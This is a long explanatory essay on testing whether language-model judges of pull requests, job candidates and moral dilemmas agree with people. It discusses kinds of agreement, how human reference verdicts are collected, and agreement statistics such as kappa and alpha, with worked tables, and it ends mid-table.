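# Whether AI models judge code, job candidates and ethical dilemmas as people do, and how to test it

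## What it means for a model to judge as people do

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now often used to make judgements. They review changes to software, screen job applicants and tell people what they ought to do about a dishonest friend. To learn how far to rely on these judgements, researchers usually compare them with people's judgements of the same cases and report the result as agreement with humans. Agreement can mean several different things, and a model can do well at one of them while failing at the rest.

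Here, "model" always means a large language model that is given something to judge. A "verdict" is the result of one judgment, which can be accept or reject, a score, a choice between two options, or a ranking.

In one software example, a volunteer notices that a library misreads dates written in the European order. The volunteer submits a short fix as a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before it joins the project. A maintainer, who has the authority to accept or refuse the change, reads it, finds the code clear and the two added tests adequate, and accepts it. A model reads the same pull request and accepts it too.

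The model and the maintainer gave the same verdict, and they could also be alike in three other ways. They might rank a pile of pull requests in the same order, from best to worst. They might give the same weight to considerations such as clear code and good tests. And they might both ignore details that have no bearing on the code, such as a long and polished description. None of these four kinds of likeness guarantees another, as an invented example with four pull requests shows. The date fix is pull request A.

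| Judge | How the judge scores | Accepts from | A: clarity 4, tests 2 | B: clarity 3, tests 3 | C: clarity 2, tests 1 | D: clarity 0, tests 0, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | 2 × clarity + tests | 7 | 10, accept | 9, accept | 5, refuse | 0, refuse |
| Model with the same verdicts | tests, +1 for a long description | 2 | 2, accept | 3, accept | 1, refuse | 1, refuse |
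| Model with the same ranking | clarity, +1 for a long description | 4 | 4, accept | 3, refuse | 2, refuse | 1, refuse |
| Model with the same weights | 2 × clarity + tests, +8 for a long description | 7 | 10, accept | 9, accept | 5, refuse | 8, accept |
| Model with the same indifference | tests | 3 | 2, refuse | 3, accept | 1, refuse | 0, refuse |

The model with the same verdicts as the maintainer ignores clarity, prefers B to the date fix, and would accept C if somebody padded its description. The model with the same ranking gives tests no weight and is too strict, so it rejects B, though it would accept B with a longer description. The model with the same weights values clarity and tests exactly as the maintainer does but adds eight points for polish, which lifts the worthless D above C and over the bar for acceptance. The model with the same indifference isn't swayed by any description,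 but it counts only tests and so rejects the date fix. Three of the four models accept the date fix, each by a different rule, so that verdict alone can't distinguish them.

Real models, too, can rank as people do while agreeing with them much less on individual answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had thirteen automatic judges mark the trivia answers of nine language models. After a correction for chance, one small judge, Mistral 7B, scored only 66 out of 100 for agreement with people, while individual people scored about 96 against their own majority. Yet it ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. A crude program that only searched each response for the reference answer ranked them equally well. Thakur and colleagues liken such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone too low but still puts the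 class in the right order. The nine models ranged from small, untuned ones to GPT-4 Turbo, so ranking them was not very hard. Still, the marks would help someone choosing among the nine, but not someone who needed to know whether a given answer was correct.

Differences in weights are harder to see, because judges may agree about every quality and disagree only about which matter most. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two responses was better overall and, separately, which had more of each of 87 qualities. On one request for a home workout, 19 models split 8 to 11 over which response was better. All 19 found the second response more specific, and all 18 that gave a stable answer found the first more insightful. The models judged the qualities of the two responses in much the same way but gave different weights to specificity and insight. Seven human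 raters showed a similar pattern, though on only 23 selected cases.

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people but give different reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, found that three leading models matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89% of 500 moral questions. When an action was wrong, the annotators and models also picked the principles it violated, such as harm or promise-keeping. On a scale from 0 to 1, their choices overlapped by an average of 0.35 between a model and a person, compared with 0.42 between two people. The leading models resembled one another far more, with an overlap of 0.69. Stated reasons are weak evidence of how much weight a model gives each principle, though, because they may not be the reasons that led to its verdict.

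Ignoring irrelevant changes is useful only in a judge that also responds to what matters. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) edited scientific claims, either leaving the substance alone or making the claim overreach its evidence. At a setting where seven models kept their verdict after about 94% of the harmless edits, they changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. Models can also miss differences that matter morally. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought much less of a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners than of one to free the wrongfully convicted, while the models rated the two as about equally moral.

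It is also not always clear which details are irrelevant. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a survey in which reviewers were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation than human-written ones, even when both had passed the project's automated checks. For refactors, which tidy code without altering what it does, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) records maintainers whose only stated reason for marking a pull request was that it looked AI-generated. This could be called prejudice, or authorship could be seen as fair evidence of whether anybody will be around to repair the code. A model that ignored authorship would judge differently from these reviewers, which would make it fairer if they are prejudiced but less informed if authorship is fair evidence.

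### Tasks without an answer key

In a judgement-heavy task, unlike a trivia question, two competent people can reach different verdicts from the same facts, with nothing readily available to prove either wrong. Cao and colleagues point out that disagreement alone does not make a task judgement-heavy, because people also disagree about questions that evidence can settle. The criterion is whether there is a single correct verdict for evidence to reveal. Code review, hiring and ethical dilemmas differ a good deal in this respect.

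Of the three kinds of judgement, judging code comes closest to having an answer key, because tests show whether a change does what its author intended, and later bugs show some of what the tests missed. But passing the tests does not settle whether a change belongs in the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency. That adjustment was large, because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years before. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025 and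 had a single attempt with no feedback, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do, but they do show that much of the decision depends on things the tests don't measure. *What Makes a GitHub Issue Ready for Copilot?* (2025) summarises earlier research which found that maintainers consider quality and fit with the project's style and architecture as well as test coverage.

An employer can check its hiring decisions against outcomes only late and in part. After a year it can see how a recruit is doing, but it doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected, usually the majority, would have done. The manager's opinion of the recruit is also itself a judgement. Outcomes don't provide even this partial check on an ethical dilemma. If a witness reports a friend's burglary and the friendship ends, that doesn't show that reporting was wrong, and people disagree about whether the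 lost friendship counts against reporting at all.

This affects how to interpret disagreement among people. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) call variation in judgements that ought to be identical "noise", as when two judges in one courthouse hand down different sentences for the same crime, and count it as a source of error. Prospect's review of the book, *Signal failure*, asks what the signal is supposed to be. For code, the question has at least a partial answer, since a change that breaks the library a month later was a bad one to accept. The objection seems stronger for ethical dilemmas, because two thoughtful people who differ over loyalty and justice may both be judging well.

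Where there is no answer key, researchers compare a model's verdicts with people's. Those people's verdicts are the human reference, and any claim that a model agrees with humans should specify whose they are. For *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one model rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five paid online workers had each rated. Depending on the quality being rated, the model's scores had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' and 0.03 to 0.07 with the online workers'. The workers agreed well with one another, so their ratings weren't random. They were responding to something else, and the experts' ratings predicted theirs no better than the model's did. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite preference across its graded datasets, where every model tested correlated better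 with non-experts than with experts.

### Agreeing, predicting and being right

Suppose the volunteer's next pull request makes the library depend on an outside package. A model answers yes when asked whether the change is good enough to accept, but no when asked whether this maintainer will accept it, because she has refused every new dependency for years. She does refuse it, so the model has predicted her decision correctly while disagreeing with it. We still don't know whether the project would have been better off with the package.

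Studies often conflate these questions. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested prediction. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to estimate how appropriate Americans would find 555 everyday scenes, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. Its estimates came closer to the average human rating than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. But the participants gave their own opinions, while the model was asked to estimate the average. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are already reporting a shared norm. That is plausible for laughing at a job interview, but much less so for moral questions, where people may hold a view because they think the majority is mistaken.

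A model's predictions of what people do can also differ from its own choices. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The models were asked whether reporting the crime is right, whether people report it, and whether they would report it themselves. They nearly always answered that reporting is right. They predicted that people would report less as the relationship grew closer, but their answers about what they would do themselves stayed near their answers about what is right. A researcher who asked only one of these questions could have concluded either that a model was sensitive to loyalty or that it was not, depending on the question.

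A model can judge as people do and still be wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes Delphi, a model that researchers trained on 1.75 million human moral judgements, mostly from crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected that it was presented as a source of moral judgement when it held a record of what those workers thought. Agreement with people doesn't show that a model is right, because both may share a bias, as Bavaresco and colleagues say may be true of their own results. Disagreement is also ambiguous, because a systematic gap may reflect a fault in the model, a harmless difference, or a bias on the human side, as Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*.

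### How models came to be judges

An LLM judge is a model that scores, ranks or accepts the work of people or other models. LLM judges were first used to save money. By 2023, chatbots were giving long, open-ended answers that older scoring programs, which counted the words an answer shared with a reference text, could not assess, and human raters were slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared the choices OpenAI's GPT-4 made between pairs of chatbot answers with about 3,000 votes by experts and others from visitors to a public website. GPT-4 agreed with the human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

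That result did much to make the practice respectable, but it covered only one model, since surpassed, comparing chatbot answers. It also looks less impressive now, because Chen and colleagues found that a simple predictor using only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in one of the two benchmarks. A judge can therefore get much of the way to 80% without assessing quality.

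Which kind of likeness matters depends on what the judge is for. A team that uses a model to approve code changes needs sound verdicts on single cases, because a good ranking won't help if the model lets a bad change through. Someone choosing between products needs a ranking that matches the one people would produce. In *DSArena* (2026), which compares AI data analysts head to head, people chose the report with more figures in 70% of comparisons, while three LLM judges did so in 57% on average. Replacing the people with the LLM judges changed the order of the leaderboard.

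Developers who train models on model-made judgements face a different risk, because the new model learns whatever the judge rewards. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies this method to research plans. In a check on 100 samples, the best of three LLM judges matched the majority of three experts 75% of the time on which plan was better. On individual requirements, the judges were much stricter than the human annotators. They agreed in 89 to 98% of cases where the annotators found a requirement unmet, but in only 22 to 49% of cases where the annotators found it met. A model trained on grades like these would learn to meet a much stricter standard than the experts', and might learn to address objections that no expert would have raised.

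## Collecting human and model verdicts on the same cases

To test whether a model judges as people do, researchers need verdicts from both on the same cases. How they collect those verdicts can determine how much agreement they find, and the choice of people matters most.

### Choosing the people

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Those researchers had independently varied whether the defendant was sympathetic, which has no obvious legal bearing, and whether precedent favoured upholding the conviction or overturning it. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT-4o upheld it every time, the students about 91% of the time, and the judges about 40%. GPT-4o's verdicts were therefore close to the students' and far from the judges'.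 The 40% is a rough figure because only about eight judges saw each version of the case. A larger sample would not settle whether to compare the model with the students, who followed precedent more closely, or with the judges, who are qualified to decide real cases.

Who should give the human verdicts depends on what the model is for. If it will approve pull requests, the project's maintainers are the natural reference, because they know the project's history and will have to work with the code. The people who use the software also bear the consequences, though most of them couldn't assess the change. Similarly, job applicants can say which criteria seem fair to them, but they don't know what the job requires as well as the recruiter does. No profession has obvious authority on ethical dilemmas, so a broad sample makes more sense there. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that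 human baselines in general come from a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Such a sample would suit a question about loyalty to friends, but it would include very few maintainers to judge code.

Crowd workers are the cheapest option, but they are not a representative sample. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that critics of Delphi, a model trained on crowd workers' moral judgements, raised the same problem. Pay also affects how these workers respond. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) offered participants $12 to compare 32 pairs of résumés in about an hour, with attention checks and a $5 bonus for the 10% who wrote the most persuasive and detailed explanations. This discourages random clicking, but workers can write a persuasive explanation for a choice they don't agree with, so the bonus gives them no particular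 reason to report their true preference.

### Real and hypothetical decisions

Recruiters may also judge differently when nothing depends on the answer. In *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers who were advertising apprenticeships, and recorded which applicants got an invitation. Eight weeks later they asked the same employers to judge similar but openly fictitious profiles in a survey, which 480 completed. A Turkish name lowered the chance of an invitation by seven percentage points in the applications they had sent, but made no significant difference in the survey.

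The evidence suggests that the employers weren't simply hiding a prejudice. The two methods also disagreed about applicants who had dropped out of college, which is hardly a sensitive subject, and the gap over Turkish names was no smaller among employers who took longer or seemed less concerned to make a good impression. Pickett (2025) rejects the comparison because the two parts of the study used different names, photographs and background stories. Forster and Neugebauer's reply, *Validating Factorial Survey Experiments*, again describes the designs as nearly identical. Pickett's objections make it harder to blame the gap on the hypothetical setting, but they don't show that surveys reproduce real decisions. A researcher who compares a model with recruiters' survey answers should claim agreement only with those answers.

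Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019), in *Incentivized Resume Rating*, gave employers a stake in rating invented résumés without deceiving anybody. Employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania each spent about half an hour rating 40 résumés that they knew to be hypothetical. Each employer's only reward was the résumés of ten real students, whom the researchers chose based on those ratings. Only employers who wanted good matches had a reason to take part, and careless or insincere ratings would have brought them worse matches.

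The employers gave two ratings out of ten: how interested they would be in hiring the candidate if the candidate were sure to accept, and how likely the candidate was to accept. A real invitation depends on both, since an employer may pass over an excellent applicant who will obviously go elsewhere. A model's answer can also combine the two. When Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the probability that a client would hire a freelancer, they noted that its answer might also reflect how likely the freelancer was to accept.

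Incentivised résumé rating is limited because employers rate candidates rather than make job offers. The researchers also ignored preferences about race and gender when they picked the real students, so employers did not get better matches by rating honestly on those features. The method worked poorly at the University of Pittsburgh, where many employers wanted particular degrees. A civil engineering firm complained that its ten matches included no civil engineers. Employers there gave the lowest possible rating to a third of the résumés, and an extra grade point raised their interest by only 0.3 points, compared with 2.2 at Pennsylvania. When judges dismiss a case at a glance, researchers can learn little about how they weigh its other features. A set of pull requests that was mostly spam would have the same problem.

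### Blinding and keeping each verdict

Researchers usually hide details that they don't want to influence the judges, as METR hid authorship from its maintainers. Judges should not see one another's verdicts or the model's either, because agreement could then come from copying. Blinding makes a verdict better evidence about the code, but worse evidence about what a maintainer would ordinarily do when she knows who sent the change.

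Keeping only the majority verdict hides how much people disagreed. *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which compares models and people on the fair division of goods, gives an example. Suppose three of four people accept a division and a model accepts it all four times. The model matches 75% of the individual answers but 100% of the majority answers. If the file records only "accept", a reader can't tell this case from one where all four people agreed.

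Models do differ from people in this way. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a repeat of the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Larger models came close to people's overall preferences, but they held them almost without exception where people were divided. Researchers who had kept only majority labels would have missed this. (Pooling verdicts causes further problems when it comes to scoring.)

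### Questioning the model

People and models should get the same instructions, answer format and tools, as *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends, but this can be difficult. The federal judges could open the full trial judgments, which averaged about 229,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but GPT-4o could take in only 128,000. It worked from summaries it had written itself, so only the judges had access to any details the summaries left out.

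The wording has to match too, especially on whether the model is giving its own verdict or predicting other people's. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, the models' own verdict was, on average, to report more than 90% of the crimes, but they predicted that people would report only about half. The researchers then checked the predictions against four human annotators on 80 cases and found a rank correlation above 0.90. This is weak evidence that the predictions were accurate, because the annotators had judged whether each crime *should* be reported, not whether people would report it.

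Asking a model to predict people's verdicts doesn't guarantee a closer match. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to predict the judges' decisions, its answers came no closer to them.

Giving a model a professional role doesn't necessarily make it judge like a professional. Posner and Saran told GPT-4o that it was an appeals judge at the international tribunal, and it still decided more like a student than a federal judge. The federal judges were also standing in for the tribunal's judges, but they had years of experience on the bench. A role in a prompt may change a model's tone or the standard it applies without giving it the habits of people who do the job. A sensible check is to run the same cases with and without the role.

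A model can also give different verdicts on the same case when asked again, so a single answer may mislead. There are two common ways to find out how often it would accept. One is to have the model answer immediately and read the probabilities it assigns to "accept" and "refuse" as its next word. This takes little compute and gives exact probabilities, but it works only if the model doesn't reason first. The other is to let the model reason, record its verdict, and repeat this many times.

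Reading the probabilities after one round of reasoning doesn't combine the advantages of both, because, as Maia Polo and colleagues explain, the reasoning has already pushed the verdict one way. The probability that a researcher wants is an average over all the lines of reasoning the model might follow:

P(accept) = sum over lines of reasoning of P(reasoning) × P(accept given that reasoning)

Suppose a model detects a risky new dependency in 60% of its attempts and then accepts the pull request with probability 0.05. In the other 40% it misses the dependency and accepts with probability 0.90. Its overall probability of accepting is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39, but someone who reads the probability after one attempt will see either 0.05 or 0.90. Sampling verdicts repeatedly gives an estimate of the overall probability, but with 25 samples the standard error is still about 0.10.

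Repeated runs of one model can't replace a panel of human judges. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each version of the appeal, and point out that these runs differ only through chance in the model's output, whereas human judges differ in experience and outlook. The runs can also differ very little. Hoffmann and colleagues used a model to score 172,800 pairings of freelancer and project three times each, and only 2.48% of the pairings got different scores. The model's consistency doesn't indicate how much recruiters would disagree.

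### Cases the model may have seen

Agreement means less if the cases and the human verdicts were in the model's training data, because the model may be recalling the answers. This is called contamination. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* illustrates this with four models, the newest from 2024. They reproduced people's judgements on 30 moral scenarios that were in the training data or close to it, but differed from people when small wording changes altered the meaning. For example, people thought it unethical to set traps for stray cats but ethical to set them for rats. The models' success on the familiar wording was therefore poor evidence that they would judge a new case as people do.

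Posner and Saran avoided published cases partly because a model may have seen them in training, and used an experiment with invented defendants instead. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since the real appeal behind the experiment and the federal judges' results had both been public for years. New cases are safer, as are old cases changed in ways that should alter the verdict. The problem is acute for pull requests because public projects display their decisions next to the code.

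### JudgmentBench and the form of the question

The form of a question can change what experts appear to think, even with the right experts and fresh cases. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing two forms of question on 30 legal tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting a reply brief and checking a contract for clauses that a takeover would trigger. For each task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, following instructions to be excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision, completeness and nuance. The researchers therefore had an intended ranking of the answers that did not depend on either form of question.

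Fifty-one practising attorneys, with a median of ten years' experience, took part. Eleven worked through their firms' pro bono programmes and the rest were paid, typically $100 to $150 an hour. Each attorney alternated between two kinds of task. In one, they scored three answers against a rubric, a list of specific points to award or deduct. In the other, they compared the three answers two at a time and chose the better one, with no ties allowed. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences.

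| | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, pooling attorneys on each task | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single comparisons that favour the intended winner (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The pairwise preferences recovered the intended order far better than the rubrics and took less than half the time. But the 0.908 overstates how reliable individual attorneys were, because it pools about 17 attorneys' choices on each pair, which cancels out much of their disagreement. A single choice favoured the intended winner only two times in three. The rubrics did badly largely because both answers got the same points on about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria, so better rubrics might have recovered the order more accurately.

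The intended order is also a questionable standard. The higher-level answer was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues later had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the attorneys repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, about two-thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. The attorneys may have been biased, or longer legal work may often cover more of what a client needs. The rewriting could also have changed more than length. Attorneys with at least 20 years' experience chose the intended winner only 55.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for those with four to seven years. The more experienced attorneys might have been worse at the task, or less impressed by the answers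 a model writes when told to be excellent.

The form of the question therefore changes the human verdicts that models are compared against. The attorneys barely distinguished excellent work from intermediate work when they used rubrics, but did so fairly well when they made comparisons, apparently relying heavily on length. Agreement between the attorneys and the small model GPT-5.4-mini also depended on the format, so no single figure describes it. Their rank correlation was 0.242 when both used rubrics and 0.611 when both made comparisons.

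All eight models Yang and colleagues tested also recovered the intended order better by comparing answers than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended winner in 89.0% of comparisons, and the attorneys did in 66.9%. But an earlier Claude model wrote the answers, and always picking the longer one would have found the intended winner even more often, so this doesn't make Opus 4.8 a better judge of legal work.

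The researchers generated 50 versions of each answer, so different attorneys compared the same two texts only three times. The data therefore can't show how well two attorneys agree on an identical pair, which is the most important baseline for judging a model's agreement with them.

### A data set for pull requests

A sound data set for comparing models with maintainers would need the following:

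- Pull requests that postdate the training data of every model in the test, with plenty of borderline cases and few that a maintainer would dismiss at a glance. The researchers should keep the verdicts private until testing is over.
- At least five maintainers for each pull request, all from the project concerned, or every maintainer if there are fewer. Each should judge alone, and see some of the same changes again weeks later to measure their own consistency.
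- The same code, project guidelines and test results for people and models, without the author's name, signs of AI authorship or earlier review comments. A separate set with the authors visible would show how much blinding matters.
- Two separate questions for both sides: "Would you accept this change as it stands?" and "Would most of this project's maintainers accept it?" On some cases, both should also choose the better of two changes.
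- A real stake, adapted from incentivised résumé rating: the maintainers' verdicts determine which waiting contributions reach them first. Any payment should be for time, with no bonus for persuasive explanations.
- Every individual verdict, with the judge, the time taken and the order of the cases. For models, the file should also hold the exact prompt, any assigned role, the settings and every repeated answer.
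- A public account of how many people took part, their qualifications and recruitment, the conditions they worked under and their pay. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, already asks for these details about human baselines.

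## Scoring agreement when people disagree with one another

Suppose a maintainer and a model judge the same 200 pull requests. The maintainer accepts 140 of them and the model accepts 170.

| | Model accepts | Model refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer accepts | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Maintainer refuses | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

They agree on 150 pull requests, or 75%. That is only slightly better than a program that accepts every pull request unread, which would agree with this maintainer 70% of the time because she accepts 70% of them.

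### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Imagine that the model handed out its 170 acceptances and 30 refusals at random. The maintainer accepts 70% of the pull requests and the model 85%, so both would accept 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of them, and both would refuse 0.30 × 0.15 = 4.5%. Chance agreement is therefore 64%. Perfect agreement would be 36 points above that, and the model managed 11 of the 36:

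kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.31

The program that accepts everything has a chance agreement of 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 70%. Its observed agreement is also 70%, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the verdicts divide. If both judges accepted half of the pull requests and still agreed on 75%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.5. Now suppose two judges each accept 95 of 100 pull requests and have no refusals in common. They agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa falls just below zero. A low kappa can therefore come from a poor judge or from a set of cases that nearly all get the same verdict.

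Kappa also gives equal weight to both kinds of disagreement. In the table, the model accepted 40 of the 60 changes that the maintainer refused. For a project that merged code based on the model's decisions, those 40 would be a far bigger problem than the 10 good changes the model refused. Publishing the whole table, not only the kappa, lets readers see how many disagreements are of each kind.

### Scores, larger panels and leniency

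When verdicts are scores from 1 to 5, plain kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as disagreeing just as much as a 1 and a 5. Weighted kappa penalizes larger gaps more, usually by squaring them, so a one-point gap has a penalty of 1 and a four-point gap has a penalty of 16. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average observed penalty to the average penalty expected by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, but it also works with several judges, missing verdicts and ordered scales. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) chose it for these reasons in *AltRA-Test*, their work on replacing human annotators. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each judge's own acceptance rate, while alpha pools all the judges' verdicts, so a difference in overall leniency lowers the score more under alpha. In the pull-request example, alpha is about 0.28, slightly below kappa, and the program that accepts everything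 gets −0.17, compared with 0 under kappa.

A model can score every item higher than a person does, by the same amount, without lowering the correlation between them. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Suppose a maintainer gives four pull requests scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both correlations are 1, though the two never gave the same score. Weighted kappa is 0.71 and plain kappa is −0.23. If both accept anything with a score of at least 3, the maintainer accepts two changes and the model accepts three.

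Readers who see only the correlation won't learn of the model's extra point.

### Measuring people in the same way

A kappa of 0.31 between a model and a maintainer is poor if two maintainers reach 0.80 with each other, but about as high as anyone could expect if they reach 0.35. This human baseline can be surprisingly low. METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged.

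The comparison is fair only if researchers measure the model and the people in the same way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, does this well on a small scale, comparing one individual with another in both cases. Two annotators labelled each of 90 responses. The average kappa was 0.71 between the LLM judge and a single annotator, and 0.76 between two annotators.

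By contrast, *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports the average correlation between pairs of human raters, but reports its LLM judge's correlation with the raters' consensus. This favours the judge, because a consensus is easier to match than an individual rater.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's measured agreement with people depends on whether it is compared with one person or with the average of several. Five models and three people each scored 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. On "task quality", which covers whether an answer meets checkable requirements, the average correlation was 0.418 between a model and one person, and 0.474 between two people. When the researchers compared the same model scores with the average of the three people, the correlation rose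 to 0.519, so the models appeared to agree with people more closely than people agreed with one another.

The rise is pure arithmetic. Each person's score reflects something that the raters share and something peculiar to that rater, such as a mood or a misreading. Averaging cancels much of the peculiar part. If people's scores are about equally spread out, the effect is:

correlation with the average of k people = correlation with one person × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation between two people))

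With three people this gives 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948) = 0.519, exactly the figure that Mukherjee and colleagues report.

To give people the same advantage, the researchers held out one rater at a time and compared both that rater and the models with the average of the other two. They reported the results as angles, which correspond to correlations of about 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the held-out person.

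| Compared with | Average model | Person |
|---|---|---|
| One other person | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| The average of two other people | about 0.49 | about 0.55 |
| The average of all three people | 0.519 | about 0.81 |

The last human figure is derived from the 0.474 and is misleadingly high because the person's own score makes up a third of the average. Each of the first two rows compares people and models fairly, and people are ahead by about the same margin in both. Comparing the 0.519 with the 0.474, which is in a different row, wrongly makes the models look better than people. These figures are averages, and the best of the five models did slightly better than a held-out person on task quality.

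Agreement between people isn't a ceiling for models, although it is often described as one, including in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. If two people's scores have a correlation of 0.474, a judge that captured exactly what the raters share, with no quirks of its own, would correlate with a single person at √0.474, or about 0.69. A model can therefore beat the human baseline just by being less erratic than the people, without noticing anything they miss.

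A matched baseline also doesn't show whether the researchers chose the right people. In Narayanan's comparison of experts and online workers, correcting for noise would not have ruled out either panel as a standard, because both panels' averages were reliable.

### The cases people dispute

Many software researchers ask several people to rate the same piece of work, take the median and treat this pooled label as the correct answer. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) re-examines three data sets used in this way. One has 1,163 short summaries of code, with three ratings each. Another has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to their changes, with six ratings each. In the third, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of Java code.

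The human raters disagreed a lot. When six of them scored how well commit messages described what changed, all six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases. He and colleagues sorted the items into high, partial and low consensus and used alpha to measure agreement within each group.

On the 200 commit messages whose raters disagreed most about how well the message explained why the change was made, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. Most of that gap arose because a pooled label is easier to agree with than an individual rater. A held-out rater's agreement with the median of the other five was 0.57, and GPT-4's lead over that figure was not statistically significant. When GPT-4 and the raters were both compared with individual raters, GPT-4 had a small but significant lead of 0.07.

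Selecting disputed cases creates another distortion, which matching the targets doesn't remove. If researchers select the cases on which certain people disagreed, the selection itself guarantees that those people will show low agreement. Some of their disagreement will be accidental, perhaps because a rater misread a summary. Anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection has an advantage.

This advantage can be large. On the summaries whose raters disagreed most about whether they covered the code adequately, GPT-4 Turbo led the matched human baseline by 0.43 for both Java and Python. He and colleagues then put a person in the model's place, using the third rater as the judge of summaries on which the other two disagreed. This person led the other two by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.26 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Such a lead doesn't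 show superhuman judgement, because an ordinary rater can have a larger one than GPT-4 Turbo.

He and colleagues also tested three newer models, which have since been superseded. The table gives each model's agreement with the pooled label and a held-out person's agreement with the median of the other raters.

| Quality rated | Consensus | Items | Person | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
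|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit message: what changed | All | 400 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| | High | 34 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| | Partial | 186 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| | Low | 180 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Commit message: why | All | 400 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| | High | 85 | 1.00 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| | Partial | 115 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| | Low | 200 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
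| Python summary: adequacy | All | 569 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| | High | 183 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| | Partial | 318 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| | Low | 68 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

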